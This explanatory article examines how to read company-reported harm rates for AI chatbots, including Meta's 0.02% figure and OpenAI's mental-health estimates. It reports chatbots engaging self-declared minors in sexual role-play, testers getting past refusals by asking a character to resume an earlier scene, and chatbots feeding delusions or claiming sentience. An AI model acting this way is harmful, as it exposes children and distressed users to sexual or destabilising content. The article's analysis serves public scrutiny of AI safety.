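# How to read company-reported rates of harmful AI responses

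## What a reported harm rate is and where the practice comes from

A reported harm rate is a percentage that a company publishes to show how often its product exposes people to harmful material. Facebook began publishing such rates for posts in 2018, and AI chatbot companies have since given similar figures for their chatbots' responses. In April 2025, Facebook's owner, Meta, estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

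Meta was replying to an investigation, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Reporters had heard that Meta staff were worried about the chatbots, and over several months they held hundreds of test conversations, posing as users of different ages. They tested Meta AI, the assistant built into the company's apps, and chatbot characters created by users, which are available through messaging or a service called AI Studio. Both engaged in sexual conversations with users who had said they were minors, and sometimes escalated them. In January 2025, when the testing began, Meta AI did this even when the reporters had registered the accounts as belonging to 13-year-olds, or when the tester began by stating an age and school grade.

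Meta AI often refused or tried to steer the scene towards something like building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past this by asking the character to return to the earlier scene. The article does not report how many of the conversations turned sexual, so it gives no failure rate to compare with Meta's. It does quote an internal note in which a Meta employee described similar results from red teaming, which means testing a system with inputs chosen to make it fail.

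Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use AI companions. A spokesman described the use as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The company still changed its products, and accounts registered to minors lost access to sexual role-play with Meta AI.

The reporters showed what the chatbots would do when a user pushed in a certain direction, while Meta's percentage measured how often sexual content came up across all use. Both could be right. Meta had a fair point that a few hundred conversations, designed by reporters to probe for a problem, don't show how common the problem is. But a parent can't learn from Meta's percentage what happens to a child who does ask. A chatbot that would start a sexual role-play with any 13-year-old who asked twice would still have a very low rate if very few 13-year-olds asked.

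The 0.02% figure is thinly documented. The archived text of the newspaper's article contains the "hypothetical" remark but not the figure, and Engadget's *Meta's AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations* also covers Meta's reply without it. Two reports of 28 April 2025 include it. *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (Gülen, 2025) attributes it to the company as a share of responses from Meta AI and AI Studio, while People of Color in Tech (2025) says Meta gave it as an approximation. EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* credits the number to TechCrunch, a technology news site. As far as the record shows, the figure became public in Meta's comment to the press, which other outlets repeated. None of these reports explains how it was calculated.

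### What the percentage expresses

A reported harm rate is usually called prevalence. It is the share of a stated set of responses, messages, conversations or users that meets a stated definition of harm in a stated period. The numerator is the number of harmful cases, the denominator is the total number in the set, and the window is the period.

prevalence = harmful cases in the window ÷ all cases in the window

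In Meta's statement, the numerator is responses with sexual content, the denominator is all responses from Meta AI and AI Studio to users under 18, and the window is 30 days. The reported rate of 0.02% is 1 in 5,000 responses. Meta did not publish the denominator, so readers can't convert the rate into a number of responses. If the chatbots sent 10 million responses to these users in the 30 days, 2,000 would have had sexual content; if they sent a billion, 200,000 would have.

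A popular chatbot writes too much in a month for anyone to read it all, so a company that wants a harm rate will normally estimate it from user traffic, the real conversations people have with the released product. It can sample responses from that traffic and have people label each one as harmful or harmless. It can also use a classifier, a model or prompt that labels responses automatically. A classifier can process far more text than people can, but it makes errors of its own. If reviewers marked ten of 50,000 sampled responses as sexual, the estimated rate would be 10 ÷ 50,000, or 0.02%, based on only ten sexual responses.

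It is unknown whether Meta did anything like this. The company did not disclose how it chose the responses it examined, how many there were, or whether people or software labelled them. It also gave no margin of error, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.02% means "between 0.019% and 0.021%" or "under 0.05%".

The missing dates matter because Meta was changing the product during those months. A 30-day window after the company restricted role-play for teenagers would naturally give a lower rate than a 30-day window before. According to employees and documents cited by the Wall Street Journal, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also approved barring registered teenage accounts from using characters created by other users. Any window after that bar took effect would leave out some of the riskiest conversations. In January 2026, Meta announced that teenagers would lose all access to AI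 characters until a revised version was ready, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*, so the 2025 figure cannot be read as a description of what teenagers use now.

Meta also left "sexual content" undefined, so the 0.02% could reflect either a narrow or a broad count. People familiar with the company's decisions told the newspaper that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. If the reviewers behind the 0.02% applied that exemption, they may have left out the responses that alarmed the reporters. Or they may have counted every sexual reference, which could include a lot of harmless text, such as an answer to a question about puberty.

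Although a comment to a journalist can't reasonably be expected to include a technical appendix, Meta had been publishing harm rates for posts for seven years by then, and it supplied most of these details with those rates.

### From posts to chatbots

Facebook published its first enforcement numbers in May 2018. Rosen (2018), then a vice president at the company, reported in *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* that Facebook had taken down 21 million pieces of adult nudity and sexual activity in the first quarter of that year, and that its software had found 96% of them before any user complained. The 96% is a share of what Facebook removed, so neither number counts posts that nobody found. Rosen therefore also estimated that 7 to 9 of every 10,000 views of content on Facebook were of material that broke the nudity rules.

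To get this figure, Facebook sampled the content that people saw and had reviewers label it. The sample could include posts that no user reported and no software flagged, so the estimate covers harmful content the company missed as well as content it caught. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to appear in the sample than a post with one. Facebook intended this weighting by views. Schultz (2018), in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook*, argued that a piece of hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes does far more harm than one seen ten times in half an hour, so time online is the wrong measure. Facebook (2019) compared the metric to air-quality testing, where stations sample the air to estimate the concentration of a pollutant.

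Schultz, who ran Facebook's data analytics, also wrote down what the company was ultimately after:

total impact = views of violating content × impact of violating content per view

He conceded that Facebook could count the first factor but could not put comparable numbers on the second. It could only rank kinds of harm and send the worst to reviewers first. Prevalence is the first factor expressed as a share of all views, and it has never included the second.

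YouTube followed in April 2021, estimating in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules, down by more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. The quarterly estimates in Google's *Transparency Report* fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024. A series like this lets readers compare a company with its own past, which a single figure cannot do. But De Vynck (2021) pointed out in *YouTube argues it's getting better at removing hate speech* that even the reduced rate meant potentially millions of views, because people watched more than a billion hours of video on the site every day.

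Meta now explains its metric in detail. It defines what counts as a view, samples more heavily where it expects more violations, and may give a sample to two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements. It publishes a 95% confidence interval, which is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Where violations are too rare for a precise estimate, it gives only an upper limit. Meta also warns about small percentages, saying that "even the smallest number can cause significant impact to people", which is in tension with the use of 0.02% as reassurance.

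Published methods help outsiders interpret changes in a rate. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the rate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Without that explanation, readers would have concluded that views of adult nudity on Instagram had become much more common in a few months.

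Chatbot companies adopted this kind of rate but left out much of the supporting detail. In April 2023, six weeks after launching a chatbot called My AI, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, announced that only 0.01% of the chatbot's responses were "non-conforming". Snap's *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* defines the term as any text with references to violence, sexually explicit terms, illicit drug use, bullying, hate speech and several other subjects. The most common cases included responses that repeated a user's inappropriate words. Snap disclosed more than Meta did two years later, but like Meta it left out the time window and the sample size. In October 2025, OpenAI published rates for signs of psychosis or mania among ChatGPT's users, which heise's *ChatGPT* puts at about 0.07% of users in a week.

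The table lists the chatbot figures for harmful responses alongside some of the platform figures, including the most recent figure for nudity on Facebook, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

| Source | What the company counted | Window | Rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen | Views of adult nudity on Facebook | Report for October 2017 to March 2018 | 0.07–0.09% | 700–900 views |
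| YouTube | Views of rule-breaking videos | Fourth quarter of 2020 | 0.16–0.18% | 1,600–1,800 views |
| Meta | Views of adult nudity on Facebook | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.07–0.08% | 700–800 views |
| Snap | "Non-conforming" responses by My AI | Unknown | 0.01% | 100 responses |
| Gülen, on Meta's statement | Sexual responses to users under 18 | 30 days, dates unknown | 0.02% | 200 responses |

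In the last column, the social media rates are shares of views and the chatbot rates are shares of responses, so the lower chatbot figures don't show that chatbots are several times cleaner. Many people may see the same post. If a platform has a billion views in some period, one forbidden post with a million views accounts for 0.1% on its own, and the platform can stop any further views by deleting it. A chatbot writes each response for one person, so it has to produce a million harmful responses to reach 0.1% of a billion, and deleting one doesn't prevent the next. Facebook's rate also measures how well the company polices what other people post, whereas a chatbot's harmful responses come from the company's own product, even when a user has worked hard to elicit them.

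Responses also come in sequences. Someone scrolling past a nude photograph sees it once and moves on to a post about something else. A teenager in a sexual role-play may receive fifty sexual responses in a row, each building on the last and on what the teenager has shared about themselves. If 200 responses in a million are bad, that could mean 200 teenagers received one each or four teenagers received fifty each, and the reported rate would be 0.02% in both cases. Meta acknowledges that its metric for posts assumes harm in proportion to views. That simplification is rough but defensible for a feed. It is much harder to defend for a conversation, where the fiftieth response may do more harm than the first, or may only be possible because of the forty-nine before it.

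Finally, Meta's metric for posts does not cover private conversations on Messenger or Instagram Direct, which chatbot conversations resemble far more than they resemble a public feed. Researchers can check a rate for public posts by collecting posts themselves, and Meta offers them tools for doing so. To check the 0.02% figure, they can run test conversations, as the reporters did, but Meta holds the real ones.

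## What is counted as a harmful response

Before a company can count harmful responses, someone has to define what makes a response harmful. The definition determines which responses go into the numerator of the reported rate. A response outside it is not counted as harmful, even if a parent might strongly object to it.

A chatbot company usually has a policy on what its chatbot may say, and it could define a harmful response as one that breaks that policy. Counting these responses shows how often the chatbot breaks the company's own rules, but it leaves out any harmful responses the rules allow.

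In August 2025, Reuters reported on a permissive internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to the Reuters report, republished as Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025).

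Under these standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and compliment a child's attractiveness. Meta classed the line "I take your hand, guiding you to the bed" as acceptable to say to a high school student (quoted by Common Dreams, 2025). Meta did prohibit chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. But its apps accept users from the age of 13, so that limit would not have protected most of the users behind the 0.02% figure.

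Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. He said that Meta had removed them and should never have allowed such conversations. Meta removed the examples after Reuters sent it questions in August, about four months after it gave the 0.02% figure. It declined to release the revised version. In September, US Senator Markey (2025) asked Meta for a copy of the standards and an explanation of how staff had used them.

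Such a policy could affect the rate a company reports. Suppose a company's chatbots send teenagers a million responses in a month. Of these, 200 are sexually explicit and break the policy, and another 1,500 are romantic or sensual in ways the policy permits.

- Counting only violations gives 200 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.02%.
- Counting both groups gives 1,700 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.17%.

If the company then banned romantic chat with teenagers and the chatbots behaved as before, its violation rate would rise from 0.02% to 0.17%. A company can therefore look worse because it tightened its rules, or safer because it loosened them.

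It is unknown whether Meta counted the 0.02% this way. The figure is the share of responses with sexual content, and some of those may not have broken the rules, so Meta's reviewers may have used a separate, broader definition. Stone also told Reuters that Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. If so, one set of Meta's rules banned such material while a second document permitted some of it, and reviewers could have reached different totals depending on which they followed.

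The same problem affects other categories. Meta's standards banned hate speech by its assistant but made an exception for statements demeaning people on the basis of protected characteristics. The exception allowed a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, so a hate speech rate based on those standards would count that paragraph as harmless. Stone said that Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged.

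### Distress, faulty responses and harm

A clearly defined rate may still measure something other than the chatbot's behaviour. A percentage about chatbots and mental health might be the share of users who show signs of distress, of responses that fall short of what the company wants, or of people who come to harm. Headline writers can easily confuse these.

The prevalence estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) count users who show signs of distress, or the messages they send. For example, the company estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure would be the same whether ChatGPT answered those users well or badly.

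To judge responses, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and what good and bad replies look like. In one example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The sample reply takes his fear seriously, tells him that no aircraft can do this and suggests people he could contact. A reply agreeing that aircraft were targeting him would fall short of the desired behaviour.

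OpenAI did not estimate how many people ChatGPT has harmed, and it couldn't do so from conversations alone. A user may ignore a terrible answer, or come to harm after a good one or after a conversation that no system flagged. OpenAI would also need to know what happened to people afterwards and what would have happened without the chatbot. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a California court brought together several lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health, which may establish what happened to particular people but won't produce a rate.

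The three quantities can change independently. A better model would produce fewer faulty responses but might not change how many users arrive in distress. If more people in crisis started using ChatGPT, the share of users in distress would rise even if every response were perfect.

The separation is less clear for what OpenAI calls emotional reliance, because the company counts users who show heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and the product may have helped create that attachment. A chatbot that encourages a delusion could likewise add to the signs of psychosis that the company counts. These figures are not failure rates, but a rise in them could still be a sign that something is wrong with the product.

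### A 65% reduction from an unknown starting point

OpenAI counted a response as faulty if it did not fully comply with the company's taxonomies. It estimated that an October 2025 update of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, produced fewer such responses in user traffic than the version released on 15 August. The estimated reductions were 65% for difficult mental health conversations, 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI did not publish the rate before or after the update for any of these categories.

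Without a starting rate, a 65% cut could describe very different products. Take 100,000 responses in sensitive conversations:

| Faulty before the update | Number before | Number after a 65% cut | Faulty after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 7,000 | 7% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 350 | 0.35% |

Both companies in this example could truthfully announce a 65% reduction. But even after its update, the chatbot in the first row fails seven times as often as the one in the second row did before its update. The first company prevented 13,000 faulty responses and the second only 650. Readers of OpenAI's announcement can tell that the company measured an improvement, but not how likely a distressed user is to get a bad answer.

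The missing rates also make the claim easy to misreport. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) describes the new model as giving desirable responses about 65% more often, which is different from a 65% cut in bad responses. If bad responses fell from 20% to 7%, a 65% cut, good ones rose from 80% to 93%, an increase of about 16%. The two percentages would match only if the old model failed exactly half the time.

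OpenAI also published scores from test conversations that it chose because they were likely to produce failures. It warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so these scores can't be used as the missing starting rates.

### When experts disagree

Even specialists don't always agree on whether a response meets the definition of harmful. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. These reductions are not directly comparable with the user-traffic reductions, which use the August version of GPT-5 as their baseline.

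The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Suppose two clinicians review 100 responses. They both call 10 undesirable and 65 acceptable, and they disagree on the other 25. The rate of undesirable responses is then 10% if both clinicians must object, but 35% if one objection is enough. Careful clinicians can disagree because the right reply to someone in crisis is often a matter of judgement.

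OpenAI called this level of agreement "fair" but did not report how many responses the clinicians marked as undesirable, which affects how often they would agree by chance. Two people who each labelled half the responses undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. If each labelled only a fifth undesirable at random, they would agree 68% of the time, not far below the clinicians' range.

Agreement would be much higher across all of ChatGPT's traffic, because many responses, such as recipes, can be judged without psychiatric expertise. But the few responses counted in a small harm rate are likely to include many of the difficult cases. Uncertainty about what counts as harmful would remain even if a classifier made no mistakes, because people would still have to decide whose judgement it should reproduce.

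OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as it refined its taxonomies and methods, and that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones. It has already changed its test categories. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) merged separate tests for hate and harassment into one. After a similar merger in a published harm rate, later figures could not be compared with earlier ones unless the company labelled the same sample under both the old and new definitions to show how much of any change came from the new definitions.

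### What OpenAI has published since

The next figures, published in November 2025, were also relative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported early measurements from trials with real users. OpenAI said only whether undesired responses appeared to have become more or less common, and cautioned that the margins of error were wide. GPT-5.1 Instant appeared to do slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, with low statistical confidence.

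Absolute rates arrived in March 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI took conversations that broadly represented recent traffic on GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details and had the new model write a fresh final response to each. It then labelled the new responses automatically. The company published the share that did not violate each policy, such as 99.9973% for mental health. Subtracting from 100% gives the violations, shown here per million responses:

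| Policy | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 54 | 27 |
| Self-harm | 36 | 27 |
| Emotional reliance | 162 | 96 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 198 | 229 |

The table is more useful than a percentage reduction because it shows both that estimated mental health violations halved and how common they were to begin with. It also includes a category that got worse.

The 2026 figures still don't give the starting rates behind the October claims. Those claims covered every response that fell short of the desired behaviour, whereas the 2026 figures cover only responses that broke a policy. A reply that failed to suggest outside help to a suicidal user, for example, might fall short without breaking a policy. The 2026 rates are also shares of all the model's responses, most of which have nothing to do with mental health. And they estimate how often the model would break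 a policy without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) put potential violations of its harassment policy at about 0.056% of conversation turns, or 560 per million, compared with the March estimate of 466 per million for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The difference is not good evidence that harassment rose by a fifth, because the conversations came from different traffic and the company described the method as "still experimental". When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite responses in the model's own past conversations, the estimated rates differed from those for its original responses. The same bias may have affected the March comparison.

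For GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI went back to reporting the direction of change without a rate. It said online trials showed no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

### Single responses and whole conversations

All of these rates are based on judgments of responses, but a response that seems harmless on its own can be harmful in context. In a bedtime story, a parent might take a sleepy child's hand and guide her to bed. Meta's example for high school students uses almost the same words in a romantic role-play. A reviewer who saw only those words could not tell which conversation they came from.

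OpenAI wrote in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request that seems ordinary by itself can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. Someone who asks whether a medicine is dangerous in large amounts may be a parent clearing out a cupboard. But if the person asking has spent the previous hour describing a wish to die, a plain factual answer could be dangerous.

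The warning signs may be in an earlier conversation, perhaps from a few days before. OpenAI therefore introduced "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. The company keeps them for a limited time, and the chatbot can use them in later conversations. A reviewer who read all of the later conversation, but not the earlier one or the note, could still label a dangerous response as harmless.

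In tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reported that the updates improved safe responses by 50%. It again gave no starting rate. If the share of safe responses grew by half, it can't have started above about 67%, or it would have passed 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it can't have started above 50%. Either way, the earlier model must have failed to give the intended response in about a third or more of these tests. OpenAI designed the tests to resemble high-risk situations, so this failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But it suggests that the earlier model had a real weakness in handling risk that builds up gradually, which a count of isolated responses could easily miss. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newer GPT-6 Astra model was safer than its predecessor in serious cases where the danger comes from the wider context.

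Context can also show that an alarming response is harmless. When GPT-5.5 scored poorly on a test for hateful content, OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text. OpenAI's policies allow such translations, so the test had counted acceptable responses as violations.

A company can respond to this by showing reviewers the earlier messages while still counting responses one at a time. That would catch the medicine example, but it may miss a conversation in which no single response seems harmful on its own. For example, a chatbot might send a 14-year-old thirty affectionate messages, each a little warmer than the last, until the two are acting as a couple. A reviewer who approves each message because it goes only slightly further than the one before would record no harmful responses out of thirty, while a reviewer asked to judge the whole conversation might record one harmful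 conversation out of one.

A company that judges whole conversations has to decide, for example, whether one bad response in a hundred makes a conversation harmful. OpenAI's standard tests judge only the final response, while its newer simulated conversations about mental health check every response, because some problems emerge only over a long exchange. The simulations still produce a share of responses, so they don't show how many conversations were harmful. Meta did not say how much of each conversation its reviewers or software could see when they judged the responses behind the 0.02%.

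## What the rate is divided by

The same harmful responses give different percentages depending on whether a company divides by responses, messages, conversations or users. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 estimates included two percentages for each kind of distress the company looked for.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
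| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, on a broader definition |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The shares of users are higher than the shares of messages because most people in distress also write about other things. Someone who sends one alarming message and 49 about recipes counts as a user in distress, but only one of their 50 messages counts as alarming. A journalist could truthfully report the psychosis estimate as 7 in 10,000 users or 1 in 10,000 messages.

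The two suicide figures differ in definition as well as denominator. OpenAI counted users only if their conversations had explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Its message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide without a plan. The share of messages that meet the stricter definition is presumably lower than 0.05%, but OpenAI did not publish it.

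### From percentages to people

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published these estimates. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied the user shares by that number and got 560,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent and 1.2 million with signs of unhealthy attachment. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the same numbers and includes OpenAI's caution that the categories overlap. Adding the three groups to get almost 3 million people would count anyone with signs of both suicidal intent and unhealthy attachment twice.

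This simple conversion is easy to get wrong. Landymore, in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, put the number of people confiding suicidal thoughts at 2.4 million, twice 0.15% of 800 million. The article doesn't explain the number, but adding the suicide and attachment groups together would give the same figure. The Polish technology site CHIP, in *Chatboty AI wśród amerykańskich nastolatków. 30 proc. korzysta z nich codziennie* (2025), described the 0.15% as a share of all weekly interactions, which changes the meaning considerably because people have many interactions a week.

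*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. At that volume, 0.15% of messages would be 27 million a week, three times the number implied by OpenAI's own figure of 0.05%.

The same traffic figures give a rough idea of how often the signs recur in one person. For psychosis or mania, 0.01% of 18 billion messages is 1.8 million, and 0.07% of 700 million users is 490,000. These users therefore sent an average of three to four such messages each that week. For emotional attachment, the average is about five. These are loose estimates because they combine July's traffic with October's percentages. OpenAI also didn't say whether its "messages" include ChatGPT's replies, which the 18 billion leaves out.

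Weekly user counts can also overstate the number of people. Chatterji and colleagues expected theirs to be somewhat too high, because one person can have two accounts, and someone who uses ChatGPT on two devices without logging in counts twice.

*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by June 2026. Applying the old percentages to the new total gives a guess of 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with signs of suicidal intent. This assumes that the 100 million additional users are in distress as often as the earlier ones were, and that nobody's behaviour has changed since.

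The chatbot has changed. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, an older model involved in several reported cases of serious harm, and that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found a newer model less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence. If so, the share of users with signs of emotional attachment may have fallen, but the share with suicidal thoughts might hardly have changed, since many people already have those thoughts when they start using the chatbot.

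### How many users a small rate can reach

Suppose a million teenagers each receive 100 responses from a chatbot in 30 days, and 0.02% of the responses are harmful. The chatbot has sent 100 million responses, 20,000 of them harmful. Suppose also that every conversation has ten responses, so that we can calculate a rate per conversation. The table shows three ways the 20,000 harmful responses could be distributed among the teenagers.

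| Who received the harmful responses | Share of responses | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 teenagers, one each | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4,000 teenagers, five each in one conversation | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 200 teenagers, 100 each | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

In the first case, one teenager in 50 saw something harmful, and in the last, 200 teenagers received only harmful responses for a month. If the harm is scattered, the company needs to make the chatbot more reliable for everyone, but when 200 teenagers are in constant sexual role-play, someone needs to notice them.

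If harmful responses were scattered at random, the response rate would be enough to work out a user's risk. Call the rate p and the number of responses the user receives n. The chance that any one response is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So:

chance of at least one harmful response = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A harm rate that sounds negligible for one response can be a substantial risk for a heavy user. If each response has a 0.02% chance of being harmful, a teenager who receives 100 responses has about a 2% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. At 1,000 responses, the chance is 18%.

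Usage varies a lot. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours straight, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Three hours is more than 12 days of average use. A risk calculated for the average teenager would be much too low for a teenager who used it that long, even if the chatbot responded to both in the same way.

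The formula fails when harmful responses are concentrated among a few users, because it assumes that every response carries the same risk and that one harmful response doesn't make the next more likely. Neither assumption is realistic for a chatbot. A teenager who only asks about algebra has almost no chance of receiving sexual content, while one already in a sexual role-play will probably receive more in the next response.

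Suppose only 10,000 of the million teenagers ever steer a conversation towards sex. The chatbot sends them sexual content in 2% of its responses and never sends it to anyone else. The overall rate is still 0.02%, so the formula still gives every teenager a 2% risk. But 990,000 of them have no risk, and each of the other 10,000 has an 87% chance of receiving sexual content at least once. The formula also overstates how many teenagers are affected, predicting almost 20,000 when the true number is about 8,700.

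OpenAI's paired percentages suggest that signs of distress cluster in this way, recurring in a smaller group of users than if they were scattered at random. If 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, and these were scattered randomly among users who each sent 26 messages a week, about 0.26% of users would show the signs in a given week. OpenAI estimated 0.07%. For emotional attachment, random scattering would give about 0.78%, and OpenAI estimated 0.15%. These percentages measure signs of distress in users rather than harmful responses, but many of the most dangerous responses would occur in conversations with distressed users.

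*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, provides more direct evidence. The researchers ran automated classifiers over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". For most of the classifiers, most users triggered them in fewer than about 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few users did so in more than half of their conversations. Calling someone "honey" isn't necessarily harmful, and the researchers chose these people because they used voice mode so much. But if emotional cues are this concentrated even among heavy users, readers can learn little about the people at the extreme from an average over all users.

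*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All 19 logs showed delusional thinking, but only 15.5% of the users' messages did, so even in a group chosen for being affected, the rate depends heavily on whether it is divided by logs or by messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. If the chatbots wrote about half of all the messages, these 19 people received roughly 41,000 such responses. In a product that sent 200 million responses, those alone would produce a rate of 0.02%.

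Moore and colleagues also found that messages expressing romantic interest tended to be followed by much longer conversations. They could not tell whether the romance kept people talking or the most engaged users were more likely to bring it up. Either way, the number of responses a person receives is related to their content. The people whose responses are most likely to be harmful (the highest p) may also receive the most responses (the highest n), and an average doesn't show either.

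### Counting by conversation

Phang and colleagues generally counted a whole conversation if any message in it triggered a classifier. They warned that this can wrongly flag long conversations, because they give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. Under such a rule, the share of conversations flagged can be much higher than the share of responses flagged.

How much higher the rate per conversation is than the rate per response depends on how often harmful responses occur in the same conversations. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT and four other chatbots. A commercial filter marked 3.2% of the chatbots' responses as toxic. The conversations averaged 4.6 responses, so if no conversation had more than one toxic response, about 15% of conversations would have contained one. The true share is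 probably well below that, because the paper found that toxic responses tended to occur in conversations where the user's messages were toxic too.

Counting conversations instead of responses also gives less weight to the kinds of use that involve longer conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot. Conversations about relationships and personal reflection averaged about three turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. Greetings and small talk averaged about one. If 100 of 1,000 conversations are about relationships and last three turns each, and the other 900 last one turn each, relationships make up 10% of the conversations but 25% of the responses.

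If every response in ten of those 100 conversations were harmful, the harm rate would be 1% of conversations and 2.5% of responses. Dividing by responses can therefore give a higher rate than dividing by conversations when the harmful conversations are long and most others are short.

### Dilution by ordinary use

A rate also falls when harmless use grows. Suppose the million teenagers go back to school and ask another 100 million homework questions. The chatbot still sends 20,000 harmful responses to the same teenagers, but now out of 200 million responses in total. The rate has halved to 0.01%, and the company could announce a 50% improvement without having fixed anything.

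ChatGPT's traffic grew from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a day a year later, according to Chatterji and colleagues. If the number of harmful responses had stayed the same each day, their rate would have fallen by about 83%. But a growing product also attracts more people who have risky conversations, so the number of harmful responses would probably have risen too, and the rate alone doesn't show whether it did.

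The mix of topics matters as much as the volume. Over roughly the same period, technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5%, and messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Programming questions rarely lead to a sexual or suicidal conversation, so a shift away from them could raise a harm rate even if the chatbot handled every topic as before.

Risky topics can make up a very small share of all messages. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 0.4% of ChatGPT messages as games and role-play. If role-play made up the same share of another chatbot's responses, and 0.02% of all its responses were sexual, all of them in role-play, then 5% of its role-play responses would be sexual. The 5% is only an illustration, because teenagers may use Meta's chatbots quite differently from the ChatGPT users in this study, which excluded anyone who gave an age under 18. But for a parent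 whose child role-plays with a chatbot, the rate within role-play is much more relevant than the rate across all responses.

OpenAI often points to educational use when it discusses teenagers. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that, in any one week, almost nine in ten of ChatGPT's teenage users turn to it to learn something, look something up, practise a skill or get work done. This is a share of users, so it includes a teenager who asks one question about photosynthesis and then spends the evening in a role-play. The figure doesn't show what share of teenagers' messages is educational, and that share determines how much educational use would dilute a harm rate.

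The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has also said users with access to ChatGPT for Teens, a version it launched in August 2026, sent more education-related messages. More of these messages would make the harm rate per response lower in the teen version than in the ordinary one, even if both handled sensitive conversations equally well.

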